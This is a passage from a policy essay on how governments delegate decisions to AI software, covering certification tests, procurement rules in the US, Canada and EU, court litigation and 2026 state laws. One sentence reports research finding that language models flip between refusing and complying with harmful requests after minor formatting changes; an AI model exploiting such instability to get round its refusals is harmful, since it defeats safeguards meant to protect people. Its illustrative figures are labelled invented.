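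To apply the method to the benefits software, a tester would start with an application that the software had decided correctly. The tester would make many slightly altered copies, perhaps with a misspelt employer or a blurred payslip, and record how close the software came to changing its answer on each. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate the chance that the answer changes. Averaging that chance over many applications gives an overall failure rate.

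Levy and Perl take the margin from a result in probability theory called Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin *t* and an accepted chance α that the true rate lies above the bound, the number of applications needed is

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

With a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, *n* is about 23,000. If the average failure rate in that sample were 0.8%, the upper bound would be 1.8%, and the software would pass a limit of 2%.

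The same formula makes very strict limits impractical. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a car's emergency braking system and borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. Their example treats that limit as a failure rate per test, and a margin of one in a billion would then require more than two quintillion samples. The braking example is a proof of concept and includes no measurements from a real car. Levy and Perl also report that random typing errors, which are common in benefit applications, often break the bell-curve assumption in tests of language models, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

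There is still good reason to want tests of this kind. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time after minor formatting changes. A single score on a fixed set of questions can miss this instability. But their certificate covers only stability around answers that were already right. It leaves out fairness, explanations and inputs outside the chosen range, and the agency would need a separate test of how often the software is wrong.

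Levy and Perl want to move responsibility towards developers, partly because they consider human oversight of fast automated systems unreliable. This makes sense if the aim is fewer wrong refusals. But certifying the software could also speed up delegation, by giving an agency a better argument for dismissing its last 20 caseworkers.

### What a standard on delegation could measure

A standard aimed at gradual delegation would have to test the organisation as well as its software. The four measures below are illustrative and do not come from a published standard, and the results for the benefits agency are invented.

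| Measure | Invented result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Caseworkers correct 2% of recommendations | Accurate software also produces a low rate |
| Planted errors caught | 900 of 2,000, or 45% | Staff may learn to recognise the planted files |
| Time per review | 4.8 minutes | A file can be open while nobody reads it |
| Output without the software | 10% of normal | The agency may hold the drill in a quiet week |

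Planted errors are the most informative of the four. Airports already project images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. If the agency inserted one false recommendation into every 200 files, each caseworker would see about 100 a year. Reviewing all the planted files would take the staff 160 hours, or 0.5% of their time.

Estimating how many errors caseworkers miss takes both the override rate and the result of this test. Caseworkers who correct 2% of 400,000 recommendations a year make 8,000 corrections. If every correction is right and the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, those 8,000 are about 45% of all the errors. The total would then be about 17,800, of which about 9,800 got through.

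The drill measures how much the agency depends on the software. At the old pace of 48 minutes per file, 20 caseworkers could decide 40,000 applications a year without it. A one-week failure would leave almost 7,000 people waiting. The agency could also estimate each year how long it would take to recruit and train enough staff to return to manual work, and compare the result with earlier estimates.

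Someone would still have to decide what result is good enough. Levy and Perl stress that an acceptable failure rate is a value judgement that engineering cannot settle. The same is true of a rule that an agency must recover half its normal output within, say, 60 days, because it limits how far the state may depend on a supplier. The specialists who can design the drill have no special claim to set that threshold.

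The law also limits what a European committee can achieve with such measures. The presumption of compliance covers only requirements already in the Act, and an annex to the draft oversight standard matches its contents to the legal text. A test with planted errors could plausibly fit under Article 14. But that article does not require an organisation to be able to work without the system, so following a clause on returning to manual work would not create a presumption of compliance. A regulator with wider powers, an insurer or a customer would have to require organisations to follow such a clause.

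## The case for government purchasing rules

Governments buy much of the software that helps them make decisions. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes US senator Gary Peters, who said in 2023 that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Experts think the share is higher in states and cities, which are less likely to have staff who can build such tools.

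Supporters of purchasing rules argue that a supplier that wants a contract has to accept the buyer's terms, so a government can demand regular tests or a way to return to manual work without passing a law or waiting for a standard. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls public procurement, or government purchasing, a "critical regulatory lever" that researchers and policymakers have overlooked.

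### How a purchase makes policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that officials who buy a machine-learning system are often making policy without noticing. Their opening example is COMPAS, a program that Wisconsin judges consulted at sentencing to estimate how likely a person was to commit another crime. One defendant, Eric Loomis, challenged its use, partly because it might take gender into account. The state said the program compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. The case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court, but no court could establish how the program used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger find no evidence that officials discussed the question when they bought the program, and conclude that the state left the choice to the supplier.

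That choice mattered because women reoffend less often than men on average, so a program that ignores gender may overstate the risk a woman poses, while one that includes it may treat a man more harshly for being a man. The benefits agency's software requires a similar choice about the cut-off above which it recommends refusal. A lower cut-off stops more fraud but turns away more people who qualify. If the agency keeps the default setting, it adopts the supplier's view of how many wrong refusals are acceptable.

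Procurement law does little to make such choices public. It is designed to secure a good price, fair bidding and competition. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract, and the federal requirement to publish rules and take comments does not cover contracts or agency management. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to replace this "procurement mindset" with a policymaking one, with expert deliberation, public participation and a written record of reasons.

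Their remedy is administrative law, which goes further than better contracts. People who favour purchasing rules agree with them about the problem but point out that a government buyer can ask suppliers many of the same questions in its next tender.

### A contract from planning to renewal

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees spending and management across the US executive branch, issued terms for buying AI. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers a purchase from planning to the end of the contract. Suppose it applied to the benefits agency.

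Before inviting bids, the agency would bring together staff with expertise in areas such as privacy, law and IT to list the risks and foreseeable uses. Ideally, they would also write down what problem the software should solve and why caseworkers can't solve it. M-25-22 doesn't require them to consider leaving the work with people.

The agency then sets the criteria for comparing bids. If price is the only criterion, a cheap product that nobody can explain may win. The agency could instead reserve a third of the marks for a trial in which caseworkers use each product on files with planted errors. M-25-22 requires agencies, to the greatest extent practicable, to test the products on offer before choosing one.

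The contract should also entitle the agency to know which factors the software uses and how much weight each one has. M-25-22 only encourages agencies to obtain explanatory documents, where appropriate. But it requires the contract to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months, and the supplier should not have access to the test data.

M-25-22 has no term on human fallback. A purchasing office could add one requiring caseworkers to decide a random 10% of applications without the software. At the old pace, that would take 20 full-time caseworkers on top of the 20 who review recommendations. The agency would keep a trained team and could compare the team's decisions with the software's. But a supplier can't make its customer employ anyone, so whoever approves the agency's purchases, such as a finance ministry, would have to set this condition.

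To leave a supplier, an agency needs its data in a format others can use, rights to any code written for the contract, and help with the handover. M-25-22 requires contract terms that protect against "vendor lock-in", where switching becomes too expensive, and gives these three as examples.

Contract renewals are a particularly good time to check gradual delegation, because a contract ends on a known date and someone has to decide whether to continue even if there has been no accident or lawsuit. M-25-22 has applied to renewals since the end of September 2025, and it recommends that agencies set criteria for retiring a system. At each renewal, the benefits agency could count how many staff can still process a file by hand, and refuse to renew if the number is below a set minimum. The agency can credibly threaten this only while it can manage without the software, so the minimum would have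 to apply from the first contract.

### Clauses for systems that agencies couldn't explain

The problem extended beyond COMPAS. Mulligan and Bamberger describe a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. In most cases the agency had no access to the algorithm. Most agencies also had no record of what problem the program was meant to solve or how they would measure success.

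An access clause would have let these agencies see how their programs worked, and a right to share that information would have let them answer the requests. The missing records are a separate problem, since an agency can write down its purpose without the supplier's help. A rule that blocks a tender until the agency has recorded its purpose would address this problem.

A Houston school district used software to score teachers from their pupils' test results, and the scores influenced bonuses and dismissals. Teachers couldn't check their scores because the supplier treated its method as a trade secret. After they sued, the district agreed in 2017 to stop using the scores as the main reason for dismissing teachers. A contract clause letting an independent expert recalculate the scores could have exposed mistakes years earlier, though it would not have settled whether a test-based score is a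 fair reason to dismiss someone.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's rules cover software used in making decisions, whether a federal department builds it or buys it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into production. They must publish the results and update them when the system's functions or scope change. The rules also cover software that only supports an official's decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

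The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level reflects factors such as the effect on people's economic interests, how long the effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. A department cannot lower the level by adopting the safeguards that the level requires.

| Level | Expected impact | Peer review | Who may decide | If the system fails |
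|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | None | The system alone | No special plan |
| II | Moderate | At least one expert | The system alone | No special plan |
| III | High | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Contingency plan or backup system |
| IV | Very high | At least two experts, or an advisory board | A person makes the final decision | Contingency plan or backup system |

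The requirements for explanations and staff training also become stricter at higher levels. A level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for government spending and administration.

The directive is unusual in stating when a person must decide. Whether that would help the benefits agency depends on the software's score. An official can reverse a wrongful refusal by paying the money later, so the software might be scored at level II, where the agency could drop its 20 signatures. At level III a person would have to make the final decision, but 4.8 minutes per file might still satisfy the rule. The contingency requirement comes close to requiring a manual fallback. However, Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's guide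 for suppliers, mentions backup systems as well as plans, and a backup computer system would not preserve staff skills.

### The US memoranda and what they replaced

M-25-22 covers buying AI, and a companion memorandum covers using it. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees every decision. The memorandum presumes that software is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding who keeps a benefit. For such a system, an agency must:

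- test it before use
- complete an impact assessment, with an independent reviewer inside the agency
- monitor its performance and possible harms
- train the people who operate it
- ensure suitable human oversight
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate

The impact assessment must include costs and expected savings, so a plan to cut caseworkers from 200 to 20 might appear there. Agencies must also have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that performs badly. But M-25-21 sets no minimum number of reviewers, and a footnote says it creates no rights for the public, so a refused applicant could not sue an agency for ignoring it.

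An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, with some exceptions. Its chief AI officer can waive a required practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt. Software that only follows rules written by people is also exempt. This could exclude a scheme like Robodebt, because it calculated debts with a simple averaging formula.

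M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, about a year after the Biden administration issued it. M-25-22 replaced M-24-18. Testing, impact assessments and monitoring survived the change, but two protections that matter for delegation did not. As National Law Review explains, M-24-10 made agencies identify decisions that AI may not make without human oversight. An auditor could have compared these written limits from one year to the next. M-24-10 also required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. In a coalition letter, the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, asked OMB to keep the notice provisions. M-25-21 includes appeals but no individual notice, and people who don't know that software was involved have less reason to appeal.

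OMB has since used contracts for a different purpose. Edwards (2026), in *White House AI Action Plan*, reports that a December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, requires the language models agencies buy to meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The memorandum also advises agencies not to make suppliers disclose model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued templates for applying these principles, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

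The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies to use, has written more detailed rules. It published a first draft of a standard AI clause in early 2026, shortly after the government's public break with the AI company Anthropic. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the version that took effect on 19 October. Under this version, the government may suspend a language model at any time, and the supplier must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safety restrictions or degrades performance. The reporting requirement is valuable because a supplier can alter a model long after the agency has tested it.

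The clause is less helpful to an agency that wants to return to manual work. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order's value, or $2.5 million on a $10 million order. Rehiring 180 caseworkers at $80,000 each would cost the benefits agency $14.4 million a year, and rehiring may not count as decommissioning.

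### The EU's model clauses

The EU has model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. They are based on terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for its suppliers, and a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025. A buyer attaches the clauses to an ordinary contract, which still has to cover price, liability and similar matters. The full version is for systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, and a lighter version is for other systems.

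The full version turns many of the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer. The supplier has to manage risks, check its data, keep logs and build in human oversight. It must also help the buyer explain to a person how the system reached a particular result. The buyer can audit whether the supplier keeps these promises.

A contract can impose these duties once both sides sign, even though lawmakers have postponed the Act's own duties for listed uses until December 2027. The benefits agency could therefore demand oversight features now, but the clauses are voluntary, so it could also leave them out. The clauses mainly bind the supplier, so, like M-25-22, they don't oblige the buyer to keep enough reviewers.

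Each of the three regimes has a different weakness. A Canadian department must do an assessment, but the department itself answers the questions that determine its system's impact level. OMB's instructions are binding on US agencies, but the next administration can rewrite them. The European contract terms are the most detailed of the three, but buyers don't have to use them.

### Assessments, inventories and waivers

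In April 2024 a register compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario listed 303 automated tools in Canadian government, nearly all of them federal. Federal departments had published 18 impact assessments by then. Some of the other tools did not need one, because the directive excludes older systems and tools that play no part in decisions about people. Still, the public could examine little of the government's automation through the assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, listed peer review, contingency planning and the timing of publication among the directive's problems.

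The United States publishes more. Federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, and the 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, according to Executive Gov. Agencies classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. Government Executive (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of those. The department may use AI for more sensitive work than others do, or it may just apply the definition of high-impact more strictly.

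AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) also notes that agencies listed 110 systems as not high-impact even though they fall into a category OMB presumes to be. Including them would raise the high-impact total by a quarter. Some of these decisions are probably right, since software can play a minor part in a sensitive process. But each agency judges its own systems, and the chief AI officer who receives the explanation and grants waivers must also promote AI. The White House calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates", according to Engadget's *White House wants federal agencies to maximize the use of 'American AI'*.

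Guidance can also narrow what counts as high-impact AI. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to screen federal job applicants is high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the stricter rules, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Agencies must publish a summary of every waiver or state that they have none, which at least makes exceptions visible. But the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it analysed for the 2022 fiscal year, though their quality may have improved since. The 2025 inventory predates the April 2026 deadline for documenting the minimum practices, so it can show which systems agencies consider high-impact but not whether they later met the requirements.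 FedScoop reported that most listed uses were still in development or pilot phases, and many of the pilots may have been exempt.

### Objections from bargaining power to outsourcing

Critics doubt that public buyers know enough to use these powers. An agency that cannot judge a supplier's test results gains little from the right to receive them. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to share expert teams modeled on the US Digital Service and 18F, two groups of technologists inside the federal government. In early 2025 the Trump administration turned the Digital Service into DOGE, and GSA closed 18F. The proposal remains sensible, but it relied on expertise that the US government now has less of.

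A buyer also has little power if only a few companies can supply what it needs. Supporters reply that agencies can bargain together, as they do through GSA, and share what they learn. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Issues New Policy On Federal IT Transparency And Acquisition Oversight* (2026) describes a March memorandum that directs agencies to require technology suppliers to disclose prices and usage, which the agencies can then share. Even so, GSA softened several terms of its AI acquisitions clause after receiving more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) reports that an industry group still thinks parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of government work. Some civil-society groups also welcomed the changes, because they had feared that officials would use vague terms on ideology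 to pressure suppliers.

Purchasing rules are harder to apply to free and bundled tools. Tech Policy Press' *Want accountable AI in government?* warns that AI proposals in local government may bypass the usual tender process. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for a dollar, a price that gives a buyer little reason to compare alternatives. M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. If the supplier of the agency's existing case-management software adds a button that drafts refusals, the agency may start using it without a tender. The humanities grants show that officials can hand over decisions using only a chatbot and a spreadsheet.

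Better drafting can close part of this gap. GSA's clause now expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, and M-25-22 suggests that agencies require notice before a supplier adds new AI features. Neither measure would catch an employee who pastes files into a personal account.

Purchasing rules also do not directly bind private lenders, insurers or employers. Supporters expect some indirect influence, because a supplier that builds an override log for a government customer may include it in the product it sells to banks. This is plausible for software features but much less likely for staffing or manual drills, which each customer has to arrange for itself.

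Even government work can fall outside purchasing rules if an agency hires a company to do it instead of buying the software. M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally while performing a contract. GSA's clause now excludes tools that contractors use internally, unless the government receives or has access to them or the contracting officer decides otherwise. If the benefits agency paid a firm to process its applications, the firm might be able to automate the work without accepting any of the clause's terms.

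## The case for open politics instead

A legislature could pass a statute that covers both agencies and contractors, closing the gap that outsourcing leaves in purchasing rules. It could also set a minimum number of caseworkers and fund their salaries, which none of the quiet routes can do.

Supporters of open politics, meaning elections, public campaigns and legislation, accept that some lawsuits and standards are useful, but they make four separate arguments against relying mainly on quiet routes.

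### Courts need political support

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991, third edition 2023), the American political scientist Gerald Rosenberg examined whether US courts can produce "significant social reform", by which he means policy change with nationwide impact. He identified three constraints:

- Constitutional rights are limited, so courts can't hear or act on many claims for reform.
- Judges are not independent enough of the other branches of government to force a major change on them.
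- Courts lack the tools to design policies and carry them out.

Epstein (1991), reviewing *The Hollow Hope*, lists the conditions under which Rosenberg thinks courts can overcome these constraints. There must be ample precedent, substantial support in Congress and the executive branch, and either some public support or little public opposition. At least one of the following must also be true: someone rewards compliance or penalizes refusal, private businesses can carry out the ruling themselves, or officials are willing to act and see the order as a way to get more resources.

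Rosenberg's best-known example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court declared segregated public schools unconstitutional. A decade later, school segregation had hardly changed. He credits desegregation to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and a 1965 school funding law, which together let the federal government withhold money from segregated districts. *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which established a right to abortion, had more effect because doctors and private clinics could carry it out. Even so, nearly 600,000 legal abortions had already taken place in 1972.

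In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, a reply to his critics, Rosenberg predicted that overturning *Roe* would at worst cause a modest long-run fall in legal abortions. The Supreme Court overturned it in 2022, and the national total rose over the next two years even though about a dozen states banned nearly all abortions. This fits his view that a ruling has limited effects by itself, though the growing use of abortion pills sent by post probably explains part of the rise.

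The argument applies to gradual delegation if reversing that delegation would be a reform on the scale Rosenberg studied and would need money and staff. Both seem likely if the aim is to change thousands of agencies. A court can't recruit caseworkers, and no established right entitles anyone to a fully staffed benefits office.

Some of Rosenberg's conditions look more favourable. Few people have firm views on how an agency reviews its files, so a ruling might meet little public opposition. The agency's managers might welcome an order that helped them ask for a larger budget. Government support is harder to find in the United States, where the executive branch is promoting AI in its own agencies.

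Rosenberg's critics think he overlooks how lawsuits help movements grow. The political scientist Michael McCann studied campaigns for pay equity, which mainly sought to have jobs usually done by women paid as much as other jobs of comparable value. In *Rights at Work* (1994) he argued that a lawsuit can persuade people that they have a right worth fighting for, attract members and put pressure on employers, even if the claim fails in court. A case against the benefits agency could help a movement grow by bringing together refused applicants who would otherwise never learn of one another.

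Rosenberg replies that he looked for such indirect effects in press coverage, opinion polls and the beliefs of civil rights activists. He had planned to write a book showing that these effects were important, but found little evidence for them. He accepts that close studies like McCann's can be very informative, but thinks it is hard to generalise from them.

Epstein found the evidence convincing overall but objected that the argument put too much down to luck. Civil rights lawyers had the precedents they needed for *Brown* because they had spent years bringing the earlier cases. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *The Courts and Social Change* fully agrees that courts acting alone can't defeat powerful opponents, but treats this as a limited claim.

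Rosenberg's evidence is limited because he excludes lawsuits that aim to change a single bureaucracy. He also says litigation can make sense when legislation or officials already support the change. Defenders of quiet routes can answer that they mostly ask courts and agencies to apply laws that elected bodies have passed, such as the EU's limits on automated decisions. Rosenberg's evidence counts heavily against a campaign that relies only on constitutional rulings, but much less against one that uses existing statutes and works with regulators.

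### Who is entitled to decide

Suppose a standards committee decided that a caseworker should spend at least 15 minutes on each benefits file. The figure might be sensible, but no voter chose the committee, and few would know it had met.

Supporters of open politics argue that how much authority people give machines is a constitutional choice, like the powers of a parliament, because it affects who governs. They think citizens should make such choices openly. If experts decide instead, they may slow delegation, but citizens still lose control of the decision. Supporters also cite Schattschneider's point that the number of people drawn into a political conflict affects who wins it, and the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's argument that business does best when voters pay little attention.

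Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) offer some philosophical support for open politics in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. They argue that we should ask whether someone is entitled to hold power over others before we ask whether they use it fairly. Automation can create new power relationships because outside specialists make policy choices when they design a system, and nobody has authorised them to. For example, the British government tested a ChatGPT-powered chatbot to answer questions about public services, which Stone and Mittelstadt say gave OpenAI a worrying and perhaps illegitimate degree of control over how people deal with the state.

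They also distinguish legitimacy from public approval, because people can be mistaken about whether an institution deserves its power. People grow less willing to question an institution as it becomes part of daily life, which is a good reason to hold the debate before delegation has gone far.

Stone and Mittelstadt do not argue that every automated system needs a public vote. They think different kinds of power may need different justifications, and they assume that a lender already entitled to set loan terms may not need new permission. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, but their argument does not rule out a court or regulator that a legislature has authorised.

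Defenders of quiet routes say that this describes most of the institutions they use. Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and EU lawmakers asked for technical standards under the AI Act. Elected bodies can also amend these laws. This argument works well for Article 22 of the GDPR, which lawmakers wrote specifically about automated decisions, but less well for the 1974 US credit law, because Congress was not then deciding how far machines should replace loan officers.

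Waiting for public attention can also make staff cuts harder to reverse. If the benefits agency loses its 180 caseworkers evenly over ten years, 90 will have gone by the time a public debate starts after five years. Voters who want people to decide claims would then have to pay to recruit and train replacements. A contract clause or court order that slows the cuts in the meantime could give those voters a more realistic choice.

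### Courts and agencies that use AI themselves

Courts and regulators also have backlogs, and AI offers them the same savings it offers the benefits agency. To check whether another organisation has delegated too much, they need people who can follow its work without AI. If they delegate the checking to AI as well, they may lose the ability to check anyone.

The US Department of Transportation writes safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a republished ProPublica investigation, reports that the department planned to draft such rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel told a meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that "we want good enough". The department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. *Trump Administration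 Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) adds that officials thought AI could do 80% to 90% of the writing. Staff feared that their jobs would shrink to proofreading. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that agencies will find decisions made with AI harder to explain and defend.

Judges are adopting AI too. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges. More than 60% had used an AI tool in their work at least once, and about 22% used one daily or weekly. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case. Trial courts in ten states use Learned Hand, an AI tool for judges, according to the company that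 makes it.

The pressure is strongest in state courts. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that some judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning. In March 2026, a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal judiciary's effort to write rules for AI has stalled and that officials are close to shelving it.

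These examples show that courts and agencies are using AI, but they don't yet show that courts and agencies have lost the ability to judge other people's use of it. The 60% includes judges who tried a tool once. A judge who reaches a decision before asking for a draft is still doing the central part of the job, although a new judge who never learns to write opinions might find it harder to spot a weak one. The transportation plan is more worrying because its supporters apparently want speed even if the rules get worse.

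Defenders reply that courts and agencies still check one another. Former officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that judges may overturn rules agencies write with AI. The appeals court in California also caught the judge who had not checked the citations. Martin's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) proposes that the judiciary run its own secure environment for testing AI models, so that courts would depend less on what suppliers tell them.

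These checks work only while enough judges can follow an argument without AI's help. Legislatures have a similar weakness, because their staff can also ask a chatbot to draft a bill. This is a strong reason to protect the skills of judges and officials, but a weaker reason to prefer open politics.

### Quiet success can reduce the pressure for laws

A partial remedy can satisfy people who would otherwise have campaigned for a stronger one. It also gives politicians a reason to delay further action. If these effects are common, a modest rule on human review could leave the public worse protected than a visible defeat that kept the campaign going.

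Rosenberg says victory in *Roe* demobilised supporters of abortion rights. He also thinks celebrating *Brown* encourages Americans to believe they have overcome discrimination.

In a more recent example, California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025, which would have required human oversight when employers used automated systems to fire or discipline workers. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He cited a regulator's work as a reason not to legislate yet, saying that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency partly covered the same problem and that the state should first see how well they worked. He also called the bill too broad.

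After the veto, the bill's author introduced a narrower version in 2026, SB 947, sponsored by the state's labour federation. It passed the state Senate by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and Newsom signed it on 30 September.

### What the 2026 state laws cover

Supporters of open politics can point out that legislatures did act on AI in 2026. That summer, Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it is the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require annual independent audits of large AI developers.

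The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is about disasters. Its engrossed text, a version from before final passage, defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". Suppose 50 benefits agencies each wrongly refused 4,000 people $6,000 a year. The applicants would lose $1.2 billion a year, but the definition would not cover this because no single incident caused the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as substantially harmonised, so the other two share this gap.

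California's SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, sets up a system for approving organisations that assess AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, shows that the state must set the criteria by 2028 but that no company has to hire an approved assessor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a completed audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The law doesn't limit assessments to catastrophes, so an assessor could examine whether reviewers rely too heavily on a system. But the law covers AI systems and models, not the staffing of the organisations that use them.

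The workplace laws come closer to addressing gradual delegation. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that, from July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to fire or discipline someone must have a person corroborate the result with supporting information. If the person can't, the employer can't use the result. The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors.

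A related law, SB 951, applies from January 2027. When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, the employer must state in its layoff notice which jobs and functions it is automating, and the state will publish summaries. This could become a useful public record of delegation. But the benefits agency shrank by not replacing people who retired, which would not require a notice.

Another new law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that lawyers may not hand over core legal work entirely to AI. These laws limit delegation in particular jobs, but none of the laws described here limits how far an organisation may cut its staff over the years or requires it to stay able to work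 without the software.

The workplace laws passed with the support of organised workers, and their subject already worried many voters. People who apply for benefits have no comparable organisation. The 2026 session therefore shows that open politics can limit delegation when a strong group wants limits, but it gives less reason to expect a law on the benefits agency soon.

Defenders of quiet work add that it can prepare the way for statutes. SB 813 put into law a main recommendation of an expert panel the governor had convened, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The Illinois bill requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, so a later statute can give more force to a committee's earlier work. A measure that has worked in one agency's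 contracts would also be easier to defend in a legislature than an untested proposal. Whether quiet work helps or delays a statute probably depends on whether its supporters keep asking for legislation.

### Five disputed questions

Much of the disagreement between supporters of quiet routes and supporters of open politics comes down to five questions of fact:

1. Do agencies change how they work after they lose in court?
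2. Does a person who reviews a machine's recommendation regain real control over the decision?
3. Can anyone successfully challenge harm that builds up over many small decisions, each of which may be lawful?
4. Who has the most influence over courts, regulators, standards committees and purchasing offices when few people are watching?
5. Do quiet measures last once politicians and the public notice them?

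## Do court victories change what agencies do?

In the eight disputes below, agencies that lost in court responded by obeying the order, appealing, correcting only the file of the person who sued, or dropping the software and adopting something similar a few years later.

| Case | System and people affected | Legal ground | Remedy | What the agency did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands | Combined government records to flag residents for fraud checks | Right to private life | Court struck down the rules behind it in 2020 | Stopped using it; parliament later passed a new data-sharing law |
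| MiDAS, Michigan | Accused about 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud | Due process | Settlements, including $20 million in 2022 | Ended fully automated fraud findings but kept the software |
| Robodebt, Australia | Calculated false debts for hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients | No legal basis for the debts | Court orders in 2019; settlements in 2020 and 2025 | Ended the method and refunded the money |
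| Home care, Arkansas | Cut hours of help for nearly half of recipients | No proper public notice of a new rule | Court orders against the algorithm; back payments | Resisted, then switched to another assessment |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho | Set care budgets for about 4,000 disabled adults | Due process | 2017 settlement requiring a replacement | Had not finished the replacement by 2026 |
| Teacher scores, Houston | Rated teachers from pupils' test results | Due process | 2017 settlement | Stopped dismissing teachers over scores they could not check |
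| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa | Screened millions of applicants online | Rights to social security and equality | 2025 order to change the rules | Appealed; no ruling by late November 2026 |
| Criminal-history reports, New Zealand | Printed wrong conviction dates for the man who sued | Judicial review of public power | None, because the ministry had corrected his report | Removed the faulty column from his report |

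Seven of the eight agencies changed something, though Idaho and Arkansas took years. None of the remedies set a minimum number of staff. South Africa's remedy comes closest, because an agency that accepts applications in person needs staff to take them.

### Fraud software in the Netherlands and Michigan

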